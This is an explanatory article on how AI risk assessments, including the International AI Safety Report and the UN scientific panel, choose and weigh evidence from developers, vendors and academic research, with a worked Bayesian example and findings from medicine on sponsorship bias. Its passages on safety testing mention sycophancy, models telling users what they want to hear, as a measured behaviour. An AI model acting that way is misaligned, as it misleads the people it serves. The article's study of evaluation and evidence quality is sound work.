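# How AI risk assessments select and weigh evidence from AI companies, vendors and academic research

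## What counts as evidence in an AI risk assessment, and how bias gets in

An AI risk assessment is a written judgment of how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Developers assess their own models, mostly to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards. Outside bodies also write assessments, such as international panels of scientists, government institutes, and non-profit groups that grade companies on safety. The harms range from help with biological weapons and cyberattacks to biased answers and leaks of private data.

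Whoever writes the assessment, much of the evidence is first-party, meaning it comes from the company that developed the system. This evidence is open to bias because the company that ran the test also sells the model. Leaving it out is a less obvious problem but probably as serious, because on many questions nobody else has any evidence.

### The sources, and what each can show

The best-known source is the system card (some developers call it a "model card"), which a developer publishes with a new model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The developer's staff can test a model months before its release, with its safeguards switched off, at several stages of training, and with as much computing power as they choose to use. Outsiders can do any of this only with the developer's permission.

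Company threat reports cover what happens after release. They describe users the developer caught misusing its systems, for example to commit fraud or write malicious software, so they cannot include misuse the developer failed to catch. The reports draw on usage logs that outsiders do not have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have released high-level, anonymised usage statistics but that disclosure remains limited overall, so researchers infer how AI is used from surveys, voluntary self-reports and public registries.

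Vendor-sponsored studies come from firms that pay for research or help write it, and that sell a related product. A typical example is a security company that surveys its customers about AI-written phishing emails. The company sees attacks from the victims' side and across many networks, which the model's developer does not, but it also sells protection against these attacks.

A third-party evaluation is a test or review by any organisation other than the developer, regardless of its funding or access. These evaluators can run the same test on rival companies' models and check developers' claims. How much they find depends on what the developer lets them access. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs miss risks, while developers worry that deeper access would expose trade secrets or lead to theft.

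Academic research reaches assessors as preprints (papers posted before peer review) or as peer-reviewed papers. Academics choose their own questions, and someone with no stake in the product has usually read a paper before a journal publishes it. The drawback is delay, which Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure in *Frontier Lag*. They found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots, among 112,303 database records dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They then placed the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sums up a model's general ability in one number. They could score 12,668 of the papers, and in the median paper the tested models were 10.45 points below the best model publicly available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grows by about four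 points a year.

Most papers do not give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for the headline figure. Among the 746 scored papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They also concede that a paper's findings about an old model may still hold for the new one, since nobody has rerun the tests. Still, both figures show a gap in the same direction, and readers will not learn from journals what this month's models can do.

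### Why company evidence is hard to leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the labour of content moderators. They scored 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Developers' own reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. But only developers could report authoritatively on the origin of the training data, moderators' conditions, costs and infrastructure, so an assessor who refuses company sources has no substitute for them on these subjects. In interviews, Reuel and colleagues learned that developers gave such disclosures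 low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a rule required them.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration came to a similar view after a public consultation. Its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) says that firms assessing themselves have better access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation was the more mature practice at the time. It also says that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because a firm may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

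The obvious remedy is to require companies to publish more of their internal work. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association, objected in the same consultation that this would give firms an incentive to examine themselves less thoroughly, so they would find fewer problems. BSA represents the companies concerned, which is a reason to trust its objection less, but not to ignore it. NTIA accepted that outside pressure may discourage rigorous self-examination, but still wanted independent evaluation as well.

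### Selecting and weighing

Assessors select evidence by deciding which sources to admit, using a stated or unstated rule such as "peer-reviewed papers only". They then weigh each admitted source by deciding how far it should move the conclusion, using a rule such as "count a company's own test for less than an outside replication".

Readers can dispute how authors weigh a source they cite, but can't tell that a source was excluded unless the authors publish their selection rule. Even a rule that sounds sensible can bias the result. Requiring peer review, for example, keeps out a good deal of marketing, but Gringras and Salahshoor's figures suggest it also fills an assessment with studies of older and weaker models. An author who adopts the rule to avoid the companies' influence may therefore understate what current systems can do.

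Reuel and colleagues set a good example by explaining how they selected their evidence. From their structured search for third-party work, they included only peer-reviewed papers, then added leaderboards and papers that team members had flagged. They excluded evaluations that developers had run jointly with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because those covered topics outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity. They also disclosed that some of them had worked on models in the sample. These choices suit a study of social impacts, but the totals don't show who does better work on weapons risks.

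Assessments have options between citing a source without comment and excluding it. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, marks industry sources with an asterisk and leaves readers to decide how much weight to give them.

### Where bias enters

Medical researchers have had longer to catalogue how a sponsor can sway a study. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis of the data, the selective reporting of favourable results and "spin" in the conclusions. None of these requires falsifying data, and all of them have counterparts in AI testing.

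The choice of tests can bias the evidence. If a company tests a model only with its safeguards in place, it learns nothing about what a user could do after getting round them. Testing only the unprotected version can also mislead, since most customers will never use it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, examined the disclosures of leading developers and found that the developers rarely tested both versions.

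Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. If a tester allows one attempt at a problem where a determined user would make fifty, the test understates what the model can do for that user. Ziosi and colleagues list the usual shortfalls: less computing time, fewer attempts and poorer tools than people will realistically have after release.

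The format of a question can change a model's score on a safety test. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same items as multiple choice and as open questions, and scored 4,400 answers. The open format raised the score on a test of social bias by 4.8 percentage points and on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 19.6, but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 9.2. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because software extracts multiple-choice answers while another AI model has to judge open ones. The shift therefore results from the measurement and is little evidence of the models' underlying safety. A developer who sees both sets of results before choosing a format can choose the one that makes its model look better.

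Bias can also enter at publication. A company might run ten tests and publish only eight. Outsiders' findings can be published selectively too. Drawing on studies of early audits, Ziosi and colleagues report that many "external" assessments were hybrids in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and perhaps could veto negative results.

The wording of results can also bias an assessment. "We found no significant uplift" (uplift being how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it) may describe a large trial that found no effect or a trial too small to detect one. Bowen and colleagues judged that companies' published results were often too vague to inform policy. Academic abstracts can also mislead. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models, often superseded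 ones. Such an abstract can say that AI cannot do a task when the study showed only that a cheap model failed at it without tools. This can lead an assessment to underestimate risk even when no company was involved in the research.

Funding can introduce bias in all of these ways at once, because whoever pays can influence which test is chosen, how much effort goes into it and how the results are written up. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark used to compare its own models with others.

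### A worked example

How much a company's report should change an assessor's view depends on how likely the company would have been to issue the same report if its claims were false. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose one in five new models is dangerous by some defined standard. Companies report "no danger" for 95% of the safe models, but also for 60% of the dangerous ones, because their tests were weak or they interpreted the results too favorably. Out of 1,000 models, 760 of the 800 safe ones and 120 of the 200 dangerous ones would get a "no danger" report. Of the 880 models with such reports, 120 would be dangerous, or about 14%. A reassuring report therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only modestly, from 20% to about 14%.

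An alarming report moves the assessor a great deal further. The company issues one for 80 of the dangerous models and for only 40 of the safe ones, so two thirds of the models with alarming reports are dangerous, and the chance rises to about 67%. The general rule (Bayes' theorem, in its odds form) is

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if dangerous ÷ chance of this report if safe).

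The odds start at 1 to 4. For an alarming report, the ratio in brackets is 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. For a reassuring report, it is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers them only to about 1 to 6. The alarming report shifts the odds more because the company had strong reasons not to make it.

That last assumption may not hold, because a claim that a model is dangerous is also a claim that it is powerful, and investors or customers may reward it. If the company issues alarming reports for 20% of its safe models instead of 5%, the ratio drops from 8 to 2, and the chance that a model with an alarming report is dangerous falls from 67% to 33%.

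| What the company gains from | Report | Dangerous models (of 200) | Safe models (of 800) | Chance of danger after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance only | Reassuring | 120 | 760 | about 14% |
| Reassurance only | Alarming | 80 | 40 | about 67% |
| Reassurance or alarm | Reassuring | 120 | 640 | about 16% |
| Reassurance or alarm | Alarming | 80 | 160 | about 33% |

The alarming report could have the same wording in both cases, but its weight depends on what the company gains from it. Discounting all industry evidence by the same amount is therefore a poor rule, because it would treat an admission against the company's interest the same way as a boast.

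With the same invented numbers, if better elicitation meant that the company missed 20% of dangerous models instead of 60%, a reassuring report would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 5% instead of 14%. An assessor therefore has good reason to ask how hard the testers tried. A second reassuring report would lower the chance from 14% to about 9% if it came from a separate tester with the original error rates, whose mistakes were unrelated to the company's. If the second report merely cited the company's system card, the chance would stay at 14%, no matter how many such reports there were. To distinguish these cases, the assessor needs to know the provenance of the evidence, meaning who produced it, who paid for it and who controlled its publication.

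No one has real error rates for AI companies. Estimating them would require following many models whose danger or safety later became clear by independent means.

### What medicine found about sponsors

Medicine offers the nearest substitute, because researchers there can compare hundreds of sponsored studies with hundreds of others. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies under other sponsorship.

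A risk ratio of 1 would mean that sponsored and other studies reached favourable results equally often. For efficacy, or whether the product worked, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51, 29 papers). For harms, it was 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93, four papers), but that interval is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from the others.

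Some of the extra good results in sponsored studies may arise because companies fund trials of drugs they already have reason to believe in. The ratios alone cannot rule this out. But the review also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others (ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98, six papers), and choosing promising drugs would not explain that difference.

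The most awkward result for anyone who assesses AI is that sponsored studies looked no worse on standard checks for risk of bias, such as whether the allocation of patients to groups was truly random, whether researchers hid it from those recruiting, and whether patients dropped out. Sponsored studies looked better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment (ratio 1.25, 1.05 to 1.50). Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard tools do not explain. For instance, a sponsor can influence a study's research question, and the study can still pass every check.

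Sponsorship may affect reviews as well as trials, and many AI risk assessments are in effect reviews. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (2016) covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding, though a similar share of each group had a high risk of bias. With only four industry-funded reviews, the confidence interval for the ratio of favourable results is wide, from about 2 to 127. The paper therefore supports little more than the direction of the effect, which is consistent with the larger Cochrane finding.

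These exact ratios don't apply to AI, because drug companies nearly always gain from good news about their product, whereas an AI developer or a security vendor can also gain from bad news.

### Rating a body of evidence, and why AI resists it

Cochrane's reviewers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how much confidence a whole body of studies deserves. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) has reviewers first specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. They then rate the certainty of the evidence for each important outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low, using the scale that Schünemann and Higgins set out in Cochrane's handbook for reviewers.

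Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies with a low one. Epistemonikos' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* lists five reasons reviewers can lower the rating: limitations in how researchers ran the studies, results that conflict across studies, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and publication bias, which arises when unwelcome results go unpublished. Reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The sponsorship review, for example, rated its evidence as moderate on efficacy results, low on conclusions and very low on harms.

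GRADE considers sponsorship mainly under publication bias, not as a separate item among its five reasons for downgrading evidence. A set of small industry-funded studies should arouse suspicion of that bias. Given what Lundh and colleagues found about the standard checks, GRADE may well be too lenient with sponsored evidence, even in medicine.

A few AI trials test questions such as whether a chatbot (the intervention) helps novices (the population) carry out a laboratory task (the outcome) better than a search engine does (the comparison). Most AI tests don't fit this kind of question because they only give a model a set of problems, with no human participants or comparison group. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such tests show what a model can do but do not measure the risk it poses. In GRADE's terms, nearly all of this evidence is indirect.

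Studies can be checked for conflict only if they share outcomes, as when two heart-drug trials both count deaths. Two system cards may report different tests, or the same test run in a different harness, which is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. In his main experiment, with six models and 60,112 scored answers, Gringras found that a harness that split questions into parts lowered safety scores by an average of 7.3 points. On the sycophancy test, however, the same harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. He estimated how reliably one combined score would rank models for safety at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the interval, from 0 to 0.88, was too wide to tell whether the ranking would be reliable. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common format and a community repository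 for evaluation results, which would show how tests differ but would not standardize the tests themselves.

Publication bias is even harder to detect. Medical researchers enter trials in public registers before they begin, so a reviewer can look for trials whose results were never published. But Gringras calls preregistration, which means publicly recording a study plan before collecting data, "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require it. A reviewer who sees eight reassuring tests therefore cannot find out how many others the company ran.

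Gringras's own study shows that a researcher can register a plan and openly document later changes to it. After registering his plan, he discovered that the items he had chosen to measure sycophancy did not measure it. He added a proper test in a dated addendum and kept the old items as a control. Without the registration, readers would have had to take his word for the order of events. He also disclosed that he had built his software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing, and asked for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

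Several proposals would make this routine. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require registration, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a check on whether a public plan existed before anyone built the evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. *Reproducibility*, which favours a mandate, acknowledges that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, and delays matter in a field where models change every few months. Enforcement is the larger obstacle, because a journal can reject a paper that lacks a registered plan, but no editor can reject a system card that a developer publishes itself.

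## The International AI Safety Report: marking sources from industry

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing by a British think tank, the second edition was published on 3 February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references. The Report makes no policy recommendations and mainly summarises what others have found, so its conclusions depend on which sources its writers include and how far they trust them.

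### Who wrote and reviewed the 2026 edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the text. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked under him with about thirty others, and together they had full discretion over the content. Most list a university, research institute or non-profit as their employer, and none lists a company that builds leading AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

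Outside specialists commented on the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers that included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the panel. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), listed a nominee from the United States. The 2026 list has none, although Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all American.

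All five of those companies reviewed the 2026 draft (Google through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind). The list of industry reviewers has 18 names, including Cohere, IBM, Hugging Face, LG AI Research and Naver. OpenAI was not on the 2025 list. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, was on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one. The 2026 list has no Chinese companies, although the Report cites documents from several Chinese companies.

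These lists do not always clearly separate industry from everyone else. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, appears under civil society. A separate list of informal reviewers, which includes the senior Google executive James Manyika, gives names without employers. The 2025 edition was clearer in at least one case, noting that Pascale Fung had served as a senior adviser before she took a job at Meta.

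Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own systems that outsiders may not be able to spot, but they can also press for softer wording. The Report's account of its process does not mention publishing the comments or the writers' replies, so readers can't tell what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues want to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

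In the first edition, Bengio gave the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. When a risk can grow that fast, preparing for it is more useful than reacting to it, but officials have to prepare before they know whether the risk is real. He also described an information gap between companies and everyone else, which matters most before a model's release.

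These two problems make each other worse. If the earliest evidence about a new risk is held by a company, an assessor who waits for independent confirmation has already chosen one side of the dilemma.

The second edition has a narrower scope than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise with the most capable systems, because the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. It no longer focuses on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered, and it describes itself as complementary to broader assessments, such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Reuel and colleagues found that independent research on bias is comparatively strong, so moving away from that subject probably made the Report more dependent on evidence from companies, even if nobody intended that.

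Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. They consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely more on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical arguments.

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, about two months before it came out. The first edition had a cut-off of 5 December 2024, but before it was published, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had beaten every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments. He acknowledged that there was no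 public information about how o3 performed in the real world. Still, the most important late change to the assessment came from a company's announcement about its own unreleased product, and excluding such evidence would have left the Report out of date when it was published.

### Criteria for choosing sources

The first edition included a short account of what its writers looked for in a source. Bengio conceded that not all of the sources had gone through peer review, because the field moves too quickly, but he committed the report to citing only high-quality ones and gave six indicators of quality:

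- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages comprehensively with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses critically why its authors chose them.
- It makes the limitations of those methods clear.
- It has influenced the scientific community.

Bengio did not say how many of these a source must meet, or who checked. None of the six concerns who paid for a study or who employs its authors, so a company's paper can satisfy all of them. The last one may favour companies, because researchers everywhere read the documents that leading developers publish. The items on methods and limitations are harder to meet. A detailed system card could meet them, but a security firm's annual report on hacking trends probably could not if it gives a striking percentage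 without explaining how the firm arrived at it.

The 2026 edition has no such list in its front matter or introduction. Bengio and colleagues say there only that they drew on a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence. They may well have kept using the old indicators, but this is still a step backwards from the first edition, because a reader who doubts a citation in the second has no published standard to check it against.

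### What the asterisk means, and how often it appears

Both editions mark sources from industry with an asterisk. In the 2026 edition, a source gets one if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. The asterisk appears in the reference list and beside the reference number in the text, at the end of the sentence that relies on the source.

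The definition doesn't specify what counts as an AI company, and the writers apply the term broadly. Among the first 100 references, they put an asterisk on a survey report from the consultancy McKinsey and another from IBM and the polling firm Morning Consult, as well as on system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. They use the same asterisk even though these firms have different interests. McKinsey sells advice about adopting AI, while Anthropic judges in its system card whether its own model is safe to release.

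The counts in the table are this reference's own. They take each source once, however often the passage cites it.

| Part of the 2026 edition | References | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 references | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| First 146 references | 146 | 56 | 38% |
| References 1 to 39 | 39 | 31 | 79% |
| References 40 to 146 | 107 | 25 | 23% |
| Section on cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
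| Table of threat trends within that section | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Section on biological and chemical risks | 81 | 18 | 22% |

The figure for the first 100 references probably overstates how much the Report depends on companies. The first 39 references all appear in a table of example systems, where the Report cites developers' documents mainly to show that products such as Google's video generator Veo 3 exist, which doesn't require an independent study. In references 40 to 146, the share from industry falls to 23%.

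The share of sources marked with an asterisk is higher in the section on cyberattacks, mostly because companies are the ones who see the attacks. In the table where the writers judge whether AI has contributed to recent trends in hacking and fraud, 11 of the 14 sources have one.

These counts include each source only once. By that measure, the section on biological and chemical risks depends less on industry. But it cites one company document, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in eight places, more often than any other source.

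The table covers only part of a list of 1,451 references, and the share may differ in the chapters on labour markets or reliability. It also uses the Report's asterisks as printed, and some look wrong.

### Where the asterisk departs from its definition

Where a paper appeared seems to affect whether it gets an asterisk, although under the 2026 definition it should not. The reference list has consecutive entries for two well-known papers on training a model with human feedback. The first, which an OpenAI team presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has no asterisk, while the second, an Anthropic preprint, has one. Similarly, in a sentence about speech recognition, the report cites a Microsoft preprint with an asterisk and a Google conference paper without one.

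"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 conference paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer (the design behind most current chatbots), also has no asterisk. Two papers from the journal *Nature* are also unmarked. One presents AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the structure of biological molecules, and the other presents a Google chatbot that diagnoses illnesses. In all five unmarked papers, most of the authors worked for the company concerned. The reference list doesn't show this, because it prints authors' names but not their employers.

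The older wording probably explains the pattern. In the first edition, Bengio put an asterisk on company reports and on preprints if at least half of their authors worked for a company, but the wording did not apply this authorship rule to journal or conference papers. He also warned that the marking was not exhaustive and relied solely on the affiliations given in each publication.

Bengio and colleagues removed both the restriction to preprints and the warning. Their definition is now broader than the old one, but the marking does not seem to reflect the change. Of the first 154 references, 58 have an asterisk, and none of those 58 is listed as a journal article or a conference paper.

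These omissions barely change the totals. Adding the five unmarked papers would raise the count for the first 146 references from 56 (38%) to 61 (42%). The kind of paper left unmarked matters more. Who employed the transformer paper's authors hardly matters, because thousands of other researchers have since built on the design and would know if it didn't work. Affiliation matters more for the diagnostic chatbot paper, in which a company reports how well its own product performs. Peer review may not remove the need for an asterisk in such a case, because the Cochrane review of sponsored medical studies suggests that the usual quality checks can miss this kind of bias.

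The report also appears to have marked at least one source by mistake. OpenScholar, a tool that searches and summarises scientific papers, has an asterisk, although most of its authors came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. OLMo 2, a language model from the same institute with several of the same authors, has no asterisk.

Even if the writers fixed every error, the asterisk would have a bigger limitation. It depends on who published a work and who employs its authors, not on who paid for the work or gave the authors access to what they studied. The Report cites METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, without an asterisk. This follows the definition, but METR needs a developer's permission to test a model before release. The Report also cites Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results without an asterisk, though OpenAI paid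 for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. In the section on biological risks, the source for a trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund has no asterisk either, even though the writers describe the Forum as an AI industry consortium.

A reader who takes a missing asterisk as a sign of independence will be mistaken about these METR and Epoch AI results, and the 2026 edition no longer includes a warning that the marking is incomplete. This doesn't make the results wrong. They are also a different kind of evidence from a company's report on itself, so giving both the same mark would be misleading too.

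### Does an asterisk change the wording?

The asterisk might still be useful in drafting if the writers phrased company claims more cautiously than other claims. A few claims from the 2026 edition can show whether they did.

The International AI Safety Report attributes its claim about state-linked hackers to AI companies in some places but not in others. The body of the cyberattack section says that analyses by AI developers "indicate" that groups associated with nation-states use AI to improve their hacking, and all four references have an asterisk. The list of key developments at the front of the Report keeps the attribution, with the phrase "Security analyses by AI companies indicate". But the summary box at the start of the cyberattack section says there is now "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI, and the executive summary states this as fact.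 These passages rely on largely the same evidence but give readers different impressions of it.

"Strong evidence" may be a fair description if the claim is only that such use happens. Several companies have reported it, they can see their own users' activity, and they have no obvious commercial reason to admit that criminals use their products. The phrase would be much too strong for a claim about how common or harmful the practice is. The International AI Safety Report respects that distinction, stating in the same box that it remains uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

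The Report also describes an intrusion that a developer reported in November 2025. According to the developer, an attacker used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work. The body of the Report attributes this figure to the developer and marks the source with an asterisk. The summary box omits both the percentage and the developer, and states that at least one real incident "has involved" partly autonomous hacking, with humans stepping in only at critical points.

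A claim without an asterisk also loses a qualification in the executive summary. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had introduced into real software. The executive summary shortens this to 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Finding planted flaws is different from finding most of the flaws that exist. The qualification seems to have been dropped to save space, and no company source is to blame.

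Reassuring claims need closer scrutiny because companies have the most obvious reason to make them. On political manipulation, Bengio and colleagues report that investigations by AI providers found little evidence that people widely shared AI-generated propaganda. They name the providers as the source, so readers can allow for the providers' interest in that finding. In the same sentence, they add that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure also has an asterisk, but they don't state in the text that it comes from industry. A low figure could mean that there is little such content or that the people classifying it failed to recognise it, and Bengio and colleagues don't mention the second possibility there.

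The section on biological risks has the clearest mismatch. It describes "a recently published real-world uplift study" in which AI gave substantial help with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. The sentence does not mention Anthropic, whose system card is the source. In the next lines, the report warns that earlier studies, which mostly found little or no effect, had small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants. Only one of the two earlier studies has an asterisk. The report adds only later in the section that larger studies must confirm the newer results.

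In these examples, how carefully a claim is worded depends more on where it appears than on whether it has an asterisk. The body tends to keep attributions and qualifications that the summaries drop. Five hand-picked claims can't establish this for the whole Report, but they do show that an asterisk does not reliably lead to more cautious wording.

### The case for the method and the case against it

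The best argument for marking company sources with an asterisk is what the Report would lose by excluding them. The statement about government hackers would have no references left. The table of threat trends would keep three of its 14 sources, and the section on biological risks would lose every developer's account of why it added safeguards to its latest models. Marking these sources instead lets readers follow them up.

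Marking sources also avoids discounting all company evidence by the same amount. Readers can decide how much weight to give each source, so a defence official who has seen classified reports can weigh one differently from a legislator who has not. A neutral mark is probably also easier to agree on in a project with more than 100 contributors and nominees from 29 governments. Arguing over how far to trust each company could have delayed publication for months.

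The objection is that an asterisk marks a source as coming from industry but doesn't show whether to trust it a little less, a lot less or, when a company admits something awkward, perhaps more. Someone has to make that judgment, and the writers are better placed to do so than a reader such as a minister's adviser with an hour to spare. They have read the sources, and they know how many people took part in a trial and whether anyone has repeated it.

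That adviser may not see the asterisks. The Report's intended readers are likely to read the executive summary, the list of key developments and the summary boxes, which have no reference numbers and therefore no asterisks. The asterisks are explained at the start of the reference list, which begins on page 157.

The International AI Safety Report sometimes weighs evidence in its text. For instance, it warns that evidence of attackers adopting AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which are rarely enough to say with confidence that AI caused a trend. This warning is more useful than the asterisks on those sources, because readers learn which conclusion the evidence cannot support. Naming the source in the sentence would help in a similar way, and "a trial by Anthropic found" is shorter than "a recently published real-world uplift study found".

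In their table of threat trends, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI is likely to have contributed to online influence operations, because "several sources report" that multiple actors use AI to expand them. This treats the number of sources as a measure of how strong the evidence is, but the asterisk that marks industry sources doesn't show whether a source rests on its own observations or repeats another report.

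## The UN scientific panel on AI: independent members, company evidence

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), held on 1 July to launch the panel's first report, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel the first "fully independent" global scientific body on AI.

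Members of the UN scientific panel on AI act in a personal capacity, and as UN "experts on mission" they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the panel's mandate is to summarise and analyse existing research, so its conclusions about AI's abilities rest on other people's evidence, much of which comes from AI companies.

### What the panel says about its sources and disagreements

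The members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They say they will consult external experts later. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised a comprehensive report in 2027. The panel does not mention any outside review before publication in its account of its process, whereas company staff and many other specialists commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. If there was no such review, companies could not soften the panel's wording, but outside specialists could not correct it either.

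The UN Scientific Panel on AI says that its members had full discretion over the content and used the best evidence available at the time. It promises a "balanced" analysis, by which it means evaluating data without undue optimism or pessimism. It gives no criteria for including sources and no scale for rating confidence in findings. The International AI Safety Report marks industry sources with an asterisk, but the panel's list of 386 references has no similar marking.

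The panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and dispute. According to its disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" presumably should read "unanimous". The panel doesn't say which points any of them disputed.

It handles disagreements among other researchers better. On the economy, for example, it presents both a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which full automation raises output tenfold. It also lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The list includes how far AI raises the risk of deliberately caused pandemics, but not the measurement of AI capabilities.

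### The warning, and the evidence around it

The UN Scientific Panel on AI warns that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluation methods. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel says that without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for this.

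The panel's claims about AI capabilities draw on sources including Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, and Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws in its Firefox browser.

| Claim in the Preliminary Report | Source | Relation to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Scale AI's leaderboard | Supplier to developers |
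| The best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% to 88% | Epoch AI's collection of results | Non-profit, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark |
| The length of software tasks that AI can do doubles every four to seven months | METR | Non-profit that tests developers' models |
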